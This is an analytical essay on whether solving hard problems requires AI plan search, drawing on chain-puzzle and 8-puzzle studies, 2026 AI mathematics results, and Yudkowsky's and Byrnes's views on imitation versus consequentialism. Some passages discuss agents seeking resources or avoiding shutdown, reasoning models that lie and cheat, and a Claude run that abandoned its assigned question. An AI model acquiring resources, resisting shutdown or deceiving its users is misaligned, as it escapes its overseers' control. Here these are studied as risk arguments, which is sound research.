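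*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many consecutive steps a model can carry out without writing them down. In its puzzle, several chains of equal length start from a central point. The model receives a list of the links and has to name the first point after the centre on the chain that ends at a given target. All the chains look alike from the centre, so the model has to follow the right one link by link.

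| Model | Most steps without writing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on the puzzle | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained further on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, shown solved examples | 7 |

A model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance, so these figures are generous. For comparison, the researchers also taught models to write out each step, and these models solved chains of 20 steps, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

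The limit on hidden steps depends partly on how a model is trained. Xu and colleagues found that language models trained only on chains of six or more steps never did better than guessing. Some models that had learned on shorter chains could then manage eight steps. An earlier study reached at least 15 hidden steps in small transformers by mixing easy and hard examples in training. Transformers can therefore carry out long chains of hidden steps, but ordinary training may seldom teach them to.

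Even success on this puzzle would not show that a model searches for plans. A model that starts from the target and works back to the centre never has to choose between routes, because each point on a chain has only one neighbour in that direction. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it learned this method.

### The 8-puzzle

Models don't always search well in writing either. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the solution, so an ordinary search program can solve it easily. The models could reason before answering but could not run code.

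Each model tried the same 50 puzzles with three kinds of prompt. One gave only the rules, one added worked examples, and one showed the model how to imitate a search algorithm. After a failure, the model got up to three more attempts from the last valid position. In some trials it also got an explanation of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. The table gives each model's best result across the prompts and types of feedback.

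| Model | First attempt | With further attempts | Choosing from a list of valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many first attempts failed because the model lost track of the board and tried to move a tile that was not next to the gap. When GPT-5-Thinking succeeded under its best conditions, it used 49 moves on average, although 21 would have been enough.

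For the last column, Schepanowski and Ling gave the model the valid moves at each turn so that it didn't have to work them out. They also showed it the current board and its own previous move, then asked for one move. No model solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, while GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly. The last test was harder than it sounds, because the models had no record of the positions they had already visited, and repeating one ended the run. But a model that found the shortest solution at every turn would never have returned to an earlier position, so none of the models was reliably finding it.

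Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these figures are weak evidence about what is possible now, but the 2025 results are still useful for comparing abilities within one generation. Models of that generation did well on mathematics and coding benchmarks, where knowing which steps usually work can replace much of the search. That knowledge helps less with a random arrangement of tiles, where a solver has to try moves and keep track of the results. Much of these models' mathematical ability was therefore probably amortised, in Millidge's sense, and did not require them to be good general-purpose searchers. This partly supports critics of the necessity claim.

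### Written reasoning as search

A reasoning model working on a hard problem often tries an approach, checks where it leads, gives it up and tries another. This fits the formula U(f(a)) quite well, where a is a possible step or approach, f(a) is what follows from it, and U is the model's judgement of whether that brings a solution closer. The model is visibly searching for a plan, although the plan consists of steps in a solution.

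The models with the strongest results in mathematics and programming reason in this way, so they are poor examples of solving problems without search. Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check adds another search outside the model. The critics infer that models don't search for plans because they lack coherent goals, but this inference fails for reasoning models, whether or not their goals are coherent.

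A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1. But inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. A model could likewise write that it is abandoning an approach long after it has settled on the answer.

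Models may well search internally on easy problems. Internal search is a less convincing explanation for their success on hard ones, because they do much worse when they cannot write. In the chain puzzle, they solved at most eight steps without writing and 20 with it. The content of the writing also matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made a base model less accurate. At least some of the written trying and checking must help models solve hard problems.

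The critics' better examples are problems that a model solves at once, without written reasoning or a scaffold. For GPT-5.5, these are mostly questions that would take a person a few minutes. The model could still be doing a short hidden search on these questions, because the experiments on rhymes and chains didn't test for one in mathematics or programming.

### Searching for a proof and searching for actions

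A model that searches for a proof compares lines of argument. Logic determines what follows from each one, and the model scores it by whether it brings the proof closer. If the model can only write text, gaining money and avoiding shutdown are not among the options it compares, so a more thorough search doesn't make it more likely to choose them. Chess programs search enormous numbers of positions without trying to distract their opponents, because they consider only legal moves.

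Yudkowsky's 2021 description covers this kind of search, since it allows any kind of candidate input. If the necessity claim is that broad, the success of reasoning models doesn't refute it, but the claim no longer implies by itself that a system able to solve hard problems is dangerous. A narrower claim, that solving hard problems requires searching over actions in the world, would imply more danger, but a model that proves a hard theorem by searching only over proof steps would be a counterexample. Defenders who use the broad claim to argue that such systems are dangerous would also need to show that skill at searching over things like proof steps brings skill at searching over actions, as the comparison with red and blue cars assumes.

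Interpretability work offers a little evidence against a single planning skill shared across tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models use different mechanisms to choose a grammatical article and to complete a couplet, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. Maar and colleagues also found that planning a rhyme and planning an answer involve different circuits. If both relied on one shared skill, we might expect more overlap. But these are fairly small models planning a few words ahead, and a mechanism for sustained reasoning could be much more general.

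The two kinds of search also become harder to separate when a model works as an agent. In its written reasoning, the model can compare commands, messages and purchases just as it compares steps in a proof. Even an agent whose only goal is to prove a theorem might consider running a program for a day or obtaining more computing power. These are actions in the world, and some of them would be more likely to succeed with more resources. The search then gives the agent a reason to acquire those resources.

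## The reply that the problems were not new enough

Defenders of the necessity claim can reply that a quickly answered question was too familiar to need a search, so they don't have to find a hidden one behind every quick answer. The claim is about novel problems, whereas most benchmark problems in mathematics and programming resemble many solved examples in the training text. A model that has learned from enough examples can work like the route mapper, which sent the van the right way without comparing any routes. Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that GPT-3 ran on memorized shallow patterns was an early version of this reply.

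The reply is correct about many benchmarks. It is unclear whether the reply also covers the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, because neither side had defined precisely how new a problem has to be for the claim to apply.

### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | What the training text lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen wording | The question in these words, though it contains the same question in other words | The product 27 × 18, posed as the area of a rectangle |
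| Unseen instance | This problem, though it contains others that the same method solves | A new competition problem that yields to standard techniques |
| Unseen method | A way to solve the problem, though it contains all the tools | An open conjecture that yields to tools from a distant field |
| New field or concept | Some of the ideas needed even to state the solution | The orbits of the planets before anyone had calculus |

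It is not always clear what counts as an unseen method. Every proof uses steps that someone has used before, so a determined critic can call any solution a recombination, including most human ones. A method counts as unseen when the tools are familiar but nobody has written down how to use them together on this kind of problem. New concepts are much rarer, and few tests check for them. Soares's proposal to train a model only on text from before 1990 is partly meant to test for new concepts, as is the researcher Steven Byrnes's idea of leaving models to work in a sealed box.

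### From altered problems to fresh ones

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a test, which was to give a model an example "mildly outside the dataset" and watch it fail. This tests unseen wording or unseen instances, and for a few years models often failed it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one rule in familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although the procedure for carrying is the same.

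In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes, turning school word problems from GSM8K into templates and varying the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed. They fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average. Both studies supported the charge that the models of their time were shallow. But they didn't show that the models had learned nothing general, since GPT-4 did better than chance under most of the altered rules, and people are also slower and less accurate in base 9.

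Contests use new problems each year, so researchers don't have to alter old ones. A model whose training ended before the contest cannot have seen the answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had people grade models' proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after it took place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered stronger, experimental models in two international contests later that year.

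| Contest in 2025 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad, March | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 25% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad, March | All others tested | below 5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July | OpenAI's model | 35 of 42 points |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July | Google DeepMind's model | 35 of 42 points |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest finals, September | OpenAI's models | 12 of 12 problems |
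| International Collegiate Programming Contest finals, September | Google DeepMind's model | 10 of 12 problems |

A score of 35 was enough for a gold medal in July. As Scientific American explained, each of the six olympiad problems requires a proof several pages long rather than a number, so lucky guesses explain very little. These results rule out memorized answers, but the models could still have relied on memorized methods. The organisers choose problems that talented teenagers can solve with known techniques, and Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

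In February 2026, a set of ten research questions called First Proof came closer to testing models on unseen methods. Mathematicians had already answered the questions, but The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* notes that they had never published the answers. After feedback from experts, OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had also been confident about a sixth, which turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's staff intervened during the attempts, so the proofs were not the model's work alone.

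Open problems are a cleaner test only if they are unsolved, so that there is no answer to copy. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's maintainer missed the solution. Live in the Future (2026) recounts how an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had found the solutions in published papers. Finding them was useful, but it supports the novelty reply.

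### The unit distance conjecture

Bloom's verdict was very different seven months later. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

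People gave the model very little help. OpenAI ran it on a collection of Erdős problems as a test. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. Mathematicians checked the proof by hand. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later 14,831-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version takes two earlier theorems as given. Both checks came after the model had finished, so they could not have guided it.

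The new idea was to vary the number system rather than the primes. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. They belong to the simplest of many number systems called number fields, each of which has a degree that measures its complexity. A mathematician who wants to generalise the grid would naturally pick another field, keep it fixed and bring in more and more primes. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist and had used them to design codes and pack spheres.

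This is a clear case of an unseen method. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had considered letting the degree increase but found it "a very scary dynamic". But Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had told them to look for one. Few people had looked because nearly everyone believed Erdős.

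Their colleague Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. Suppose an expert could reconstruct the proof in time t after receiving k yes-or-no bits of hints. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible sequence of k bits, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

Ten bits of hints add about a thousand to the difficulty, and forty bits add about a trillion. A surprising hint should count for more bits than it takes to write down. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to write down, but for an expert who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, it carries log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

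Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs only a short list of hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would need a much longer one. On this measure, the model's method was new but not very far from known methods. Gowers didn't expect this limit to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

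The term 2ᵏ is the size of a search. A solver without the hints has to try many directions or have learned which ones to try first, and this model seems to have done both. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, reports that it tried a vast array of ideas in quick succession, spent most of its effort on counterexamples, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. The model wrote that a high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This written trying and checking fits U(f(a)), with lines of argument as the candidates. The problem was novel, which supports one of the critics' premises, but the model searched, which counts against another.

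### A result that nobody had asked for

Three months later, Anthropic's Claude found a new method for a problem that its user had not asked it to solve. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

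In Anthropic's account of the run, an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude came up with 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the problem. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. The employee mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude also had subagents download 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the result, and later wrote a version of the proof in Lean with another employee.

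Claude got the new bound by combining two recent lines of work on the zeros with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic's mathematicians say the original step was to treat zeros on and off the line together, in one space, where earlier authors had treated them separately. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

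Here too the new method used old tools, but the search is even easier to see. Claude generated candidates, tested their consequences numerically and dropped the ones that failed. The 650 failures make it unlikely that Claude recognised the problem and recalled a solution.

### 372 problems at once

When companies announce only one success a season, people may suspect that they report only their lucky runs. Wood raised this concern in May, writing that the unit distance result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October 2026, included the number of attempts. The company published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it had given its model about 4,000 problems.

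Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions, about 234, are 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 in the first few days. Complete Lean proofs were available for 42% of the results. People had little part in finding the results. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

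A success rate of 6 to 9% is low, but selecting the successes cannot explain the proofs. Picking 372 successes out of 4,000 problems supplies only about five yes-or-no decisions' worth of information per success, too little to specify a proof that can run to dozens of pages. The results also go some way towards settling Gowers's bet. In May he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Only 78 of the October results (21%) are counterexamples.

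The methods vary widely in novelty. One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip along each edge of the region where they could lie. Nobody had proved this before for a strip of any width. Leech and colleagues still rate the paper's originality as low. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for isolating numbers such as primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI also produced this result outside its standard procedure, probably with far more computing power.

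Another paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, a step the model's proof avoids. The proof's method is unseen in a stronger sense than that of the unit distance proof, because many experts had tried the problem and could not make the obvious approach work.

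The best candidate for a new concept comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that the argument depends on, and that it was neither of the codes researchers normally use. She wrote this on the first evening, and Aaronson adds that people had understood almost none of the October proofs by then. A new code is also a much smaller advance than a new field. Still, if her reading is correct, the training text contained every earlier paper on the conjecture but not the central object of its proof.

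### A wrong answer in the literature

In one case, the published literature favored the wrong answer. Since 1947, mathematicians had wondered whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning roughly that complex numbers can label its points consistently. An influential 1996 paper claimed that the sphere has no such structure. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that it does have one, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI has since formally proved a version of Alpöge's statement.

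A model that only repeated what it had read would probably have agreed with the 1996 paper. But it is unclear from this account how much Alpöge guided Claude. The October results are easier to interpret because most of them took a single prompt.

All the models behind the 2026 results had been through reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's olympiad team already relied on it in 2025, and the later models belong to the same line of reasoning models. The results therefore answer the novelty reply by showing that language models can solve problems that require new methods, but they don't show that pretraining on text prediction alone is enough.

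### The outer framework that wasn't needed

In a 2021 discussion with Ngo about machine mathematicians, Yudkowsky described what he thought was a plausible though uncertain way to build a shallow mind that could prove the ABC conjecture, a deep statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. The system would practise on its own and memorize a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" might be enough.

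He also argued that because mathematics involves working through subgoals, a mathematician built more like GPT-3 would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search". AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Like AlphaGo, it pairs a trained network with a separate, hand-written search program. The equivalent for mathematics would be a program that keeps a tree of partial proofs, uses the network to generate possible next steps and chooses which branch to extend.

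Some of the 2026 runs did have a large structure around the model. Kakaes reports that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But OpenAI says it did not scaffold the May model to search through proof strategies, and most of the October results needed only one agent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the total token cost of solving ten open problems at roughly $2,000, which makes an enormous tree of attempts unlikely. Even in Anthropic's August run, Claude itself decided what its subagents should do.

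Prompts sometimes push the model to keep searching. When OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its proofs, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". But a request for effort includes no guidance on where to look, which Yudkowsky had relied on the framework to provide.

He was therefore wrong about where the search would have to happen, at least for the models developers went on to build. But he can still be right that hard mathematics requires search, since these models do a lot of it in their written reasoning. He could add that reinforcement learning has made them quite unlike GPT-3. If so, the result should worry him more than his forecast did. He had said that theorem-provers would probably become dangerous more slowly if developers kept the search separate from the network, but in the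 2026 models most of the search happens in the model's own reasoning.

In his ABC remark, Yudkowsky allowed for a machine proof of a famous theorem, so critics can't say that such a proof refutes him. But he assumed that the mind behind it would be shallow. If the 2026 models are shallow, then shallow patterns plus search are enough to solve hundreds of open problems, and deep patterns are less necessary than his comments on GPT-3 suggested. If the models are not shallow, then training has produced deep problem-solving in systems that, as far as experiments have found, mostly pursue the goals people give them. That is compatible with the broad claim that hard problems require search, but it counts against the expectation that deep problem-solving brings lasting goals.

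### Why science may be harder

Yudkowsky gave Ngo several reasons why he expected science to be harder than mathematics for a system without agency. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. The system would also have to come up with hypotheses about the real world, which requires a model of it. And many kinds of science require choosing experiments, which Yudkowsky described as a search for a set-up whose results will distinguish between the hypotheses.

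Choosing an experiment fits U(f(a)), where the candidates are actions in the world. Suppose a researcher thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time if one is true and 10% of the time if the other is. Experiment B gives a positive result half the time either way. The expected information from an experiment is how much it reduces the researcher's uncertainty on average. This is about 0.53 bits for A and 0 for B, so the researcher should run A. To work this out, the researcher has to predict the results of each experiment and score them, which is plan search by definition.

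This is a better argument for the necessity claim than any argument about proofs, though it isn't conclusive. Scientists can choose most of their experiments by habit, running the standard test for each kind of question, and a model could learn those habits from published papers. Ngo objected that modelling the world comes in degrees, and that a system could do a lot of science with data that others had collected, such as the output of a particle collider. Yudkowsky agreed that this would probably be less dangerous than active science, but doubted it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

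The success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Marcus (2026) argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the October system might be a step towards general intelligence, or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that is no use outside fields where a computer can check the answers. His complaint that nobody knew the failure rate was too strong, since OpenAI had said how many problems it tried. But he was right that OpenAI had revealed little about the training, and without that information the October results can't show how far the ability extends.

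A list of open problems also doesn't test whether a model can choose what to work on. In May, Daniel Litt pointed out in the paper by Alon and colleagues that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. Claude's August result is a partial exception, because Claude gave up on the question it was given and turned to a related one. Sutherland told Scientific American that this was evidence of interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

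The reply that the problems were not new enough is still somewhat persuasive outside mathematics. An open mathematical problem already has a precise statement, but a scientist often has to find both the question and a way to test the answer. The 2026 proofs provide little evidence about that kind of work.

If models turned out to be much worse at science than at proofs, researchers would still have to find out why. A model may do badly because it keeps its first idea without comparing it with alternatives. If training such a model to search more made it a better scientist, that would support the correlation version of the necessity claim. A model may also do badly because it already searches but scores its candidate ideas poorly, and then searching more would help little.

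### When a narrower claim is fair

A defender who says "novel" meant something stricter may be clarifying the claim or protecting it from the evidence. Readers can reasonably judge which by when the defender stated the stricter meaning and whether it follows from the original argument. Yudkowsky's distinction between mathematics and science meets both criteria. He drew it in 2021, years before the results, and based it on the fact that choosing an experiment involves searching over actions. Critics who cite the 2026 proofs against him on science are disputing a position he didn't hold.

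Requiring a greater degree of novelty after each success is harder to defend. Someone who took failure on altered word problems as a sign of shallowness should have counted success on new olympiad problems as a sign of depth. If the same person then says that olympiad methods were in the training text, and later that the unit distance proof only combined known tools, they are narrowing what counts as "novel", and their claim rules out less each time. Both remarks are true, but together they leave no mathematical result that could be named in advance as evidence against the claim.

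Critics can also use the word too loosely. Some open problems had stayed unsolved mainly because few people had tried them. Sutherland expects language models to find more cases of "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions", because a problem's reputation can keep people from working on it. Even a famous open problem is a weak test of the necessity claim if solving it takes two bits of hints.

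Both sides could use Gowers's measure to commit to predictions before a model attempts a set of problems. Experts could estimate how many bits of hints each problem would need, and defenders could say at what number of bits they expect models that don't search to fail. The estimates would be rough, and experts would sometimes be badly wrong, as nearly everyone was about the unit distance conjecture. But estimating in advance would avoid hindsight, which makes almost any proof look easier to find than it was.

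Defenders also weaken their claim if they reserve "novel" for new fields and concepts. Most human research applies known tools in new ways, so the restricted claim doesn't apply to a system that can do most of what scientists do. In 2021, Ngo hoped that such a system could help make later ones safe. If that work mainly needs unseen methods rather than new concepts, the restricted claim gives no reason to think the system would have to search for plans.

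## The reply that the planning was copied from people

Defenders of the necessity claim can also accept that a language model solved a hard problem without searching for plans, but reply that people had already done the searching and the model learned to reproduce the results. This reply doesn't depend on how new the problems were. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has worked it out in the most detail. He expects future AI to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think today's language models are.

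### Two explanations for an impressive feat

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, starts from the fact that an AI choosing its actions at random would have almost no chance of running an innovative company for years or inventing a new scientific paradigm. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) If an AI does succeed at such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

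One is consequentialism, in which the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes says that reinforcement learning agents and programs that plan with a model of the world work this way, and that they are ruthless unless their programmers find a way to prevent it. Such a system could pursue a harmless objective, like making a person happy, by drugging the person.

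The other is imitative learning. Developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do in many contexts, and then have the AI do what it predicts. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way. The people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, so by default the models aren't either. This explains both of the critics' observations, that the models solve hard problems and that the goals are missing, and it is consistent with Byrnes's expectation that later systems will be worse.

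### How a prediction becomes an action

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how a language model comes to copy people. Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities to predict text that people wrote. Software then generates text by sampling from those same probabilities, so the model tends to write what people wrote. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour.

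He thinks nothing like it happens in people. A listener predicts sounds, but to speak they have to send commands to their muscles, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People imitate each other because they want to, and often they don't want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, or be put off by seeing a person they despise do it. A base model reproduces either person's text without wanting anything.

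According to Byrnes, when a current model's output is part of a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. Post-training supplies the other 1%. He supports this with admittedly made-up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each improvement turns it into bits:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
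|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%, which is a little less than 99% but would still be most of the total.

The trouble is that the comparison starts from a network with random weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a network gives any particular string of 11 tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁵². A model therefore gains many bits just by learning spelling, grammar and notation, which nobody thinks require plan search. It would be fairer to start from a model that writes fluent mathematics but can't reason. If such a model had a one in a million chance of writing a correct proof, pretraining would supply about 10 of the remaining 18 bits and reinforcement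 learning about 8. The one in a million figure is invented, like Byrnes's own, but it shows how much his 99% depends on what he compares pretraining with.

Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does, citing three of the base-model studies discussed earlier. He acknowledges that his rule of thumb could fail if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. A commenter on the 2026 essay replied that developers were already doing so, and that papers from before the change would not stay relevant for long.

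### What the reply gives up

Byrnes concedes that a system can solve hard problems without doing the original search itself. This contradicts the impossibility version of the necessity claim. It also weakens the default version, because ordinary training produced useful problem-solvers by imitation before it produced general planners. Byrnes can still make the more limited claim that a system must do its own search to get far beyond what its teachers worked out.

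Byrnes concludes from this and his two explanations that superintelligence will come by one of two routes. If language models always depend mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and a different kind of AI that runs on consequentialism will reach superintelligence instead. Otherwise, someone will get language models there by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He thinks both routes lead to ruthless AI by default, and he expects the first.

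Byrnes cites human history as evidence that a system can get far beyond its data. People have the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, who had no text about science or industry to learn from. Humans still invented both, which Byrnes credits to the reinforcement learning and planning in their brains.

If this conclusion is right, the friendliness of current models is weak evidence about superintelligence, because that friendliness came from imitation and Byrnes expects something else to replace it. But his account can still be tested. In 2025 he argued that training on checkable answers selects for success by any means, so it should make models less trustworthy as they become more competent. He pointed to reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. If developers keep adding reinforcement learning and models stay as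 honest as before, that will count against his account.

### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects the idea that language models are imitators and points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. The internet probably contains a list of numbers with their two prime factors, in lines such as "10,403, 101, 103". Whoever made the list could pick two primes and multiply them. The product comes first in each line, so a model has to factor 10,403 to predict "101". Factoring becomes extremely hard when the primes are much larger, even though multiplying them remains easy.

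Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper may take more knowledge than any scientist had before the experiment. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. Predicting exactly which mistake someone will make requires knowing them very well, even though the person makes it without trying. An actress can reproduce a character's errors without being prone to them herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

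If he is right, the reply about copying is too comforting. A model might have developed methods of its own, including plan search, and we could learn little about them from its human-sounding text. Byrnes cites the essay as more pessimistic than his own view and doesn't accept it.

Most of the published replies agreed that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but objected to inferring what a model learns from what training rewards. One reply pointed out that a model has limited resources and will use them where they reduce its errors most. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to go through the reasoning that produces it, while random mistakes aren't worth trying to predict. The reply added that the impossibility of predicting lottery numbers reveals very little about the people who try.

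A commenter made the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive, however hard the task is in theory. A later reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what the models are, while his argument is only about their training task. This criticism seems right, and Alexander warned about the same mistake.

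Another commenter asked, more usefully, whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. Researchers could test this by asking a model for the outcome of a news story, first directly and then after it predicts how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, much of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps. Models do perform much worse on hard problems when they can't write out their reasoning, which favours Byrnes over Yudkowsky. This evidence favours Byrnes less clearly for recent models, because reinforcement learning has changed how they reason, and they may take some steps that a person wouldn't.

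### Data that no planner wrote

Some models have learned from data that no planner produced. In a 2023 online discussion about where language models get their abilities, one commenter brought up models of the same design that developers had pretrained on protein sequences. These models become good at predicting proteins, though no person thought up the sequences. The writer who started the discussion answered that this ability comes from evolution, which is also a consequentialist optimiser. He added that most of the abilities on Earth belong to people, not to inanimate things like rocks, so a model would get them from people.

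The answer works only if "search" is used loosely enough to include natural selection. In evolution, variants arise and some survive, but nothing predicts a mutation's result beforehand, so evolution doesn't fit the definition of plan search. The protein models therefore show that training data can contain good solutions that no planner produced. A defender can widen "consequentialism" to include any process that selects by results, but then the warning no longer applies to everything the term covers, because natural selection has no plans in which staying switched on would help.

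The protein example is also weaker than it looks as a case of problem-solving. A model that can tell which amino acid probably comes next has learned what working proteins look like, but someone who needs a protein for a particular job still has to choose one, possibly by planning. Similarly, text predictors that learn from tables of measurements pick up facts that no author had to work out by planning, but those facts alone don't determine what to do.

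### A chess model that beat its teachers

A model that only copied people could not outperform the best of those it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, and limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or saw a board. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

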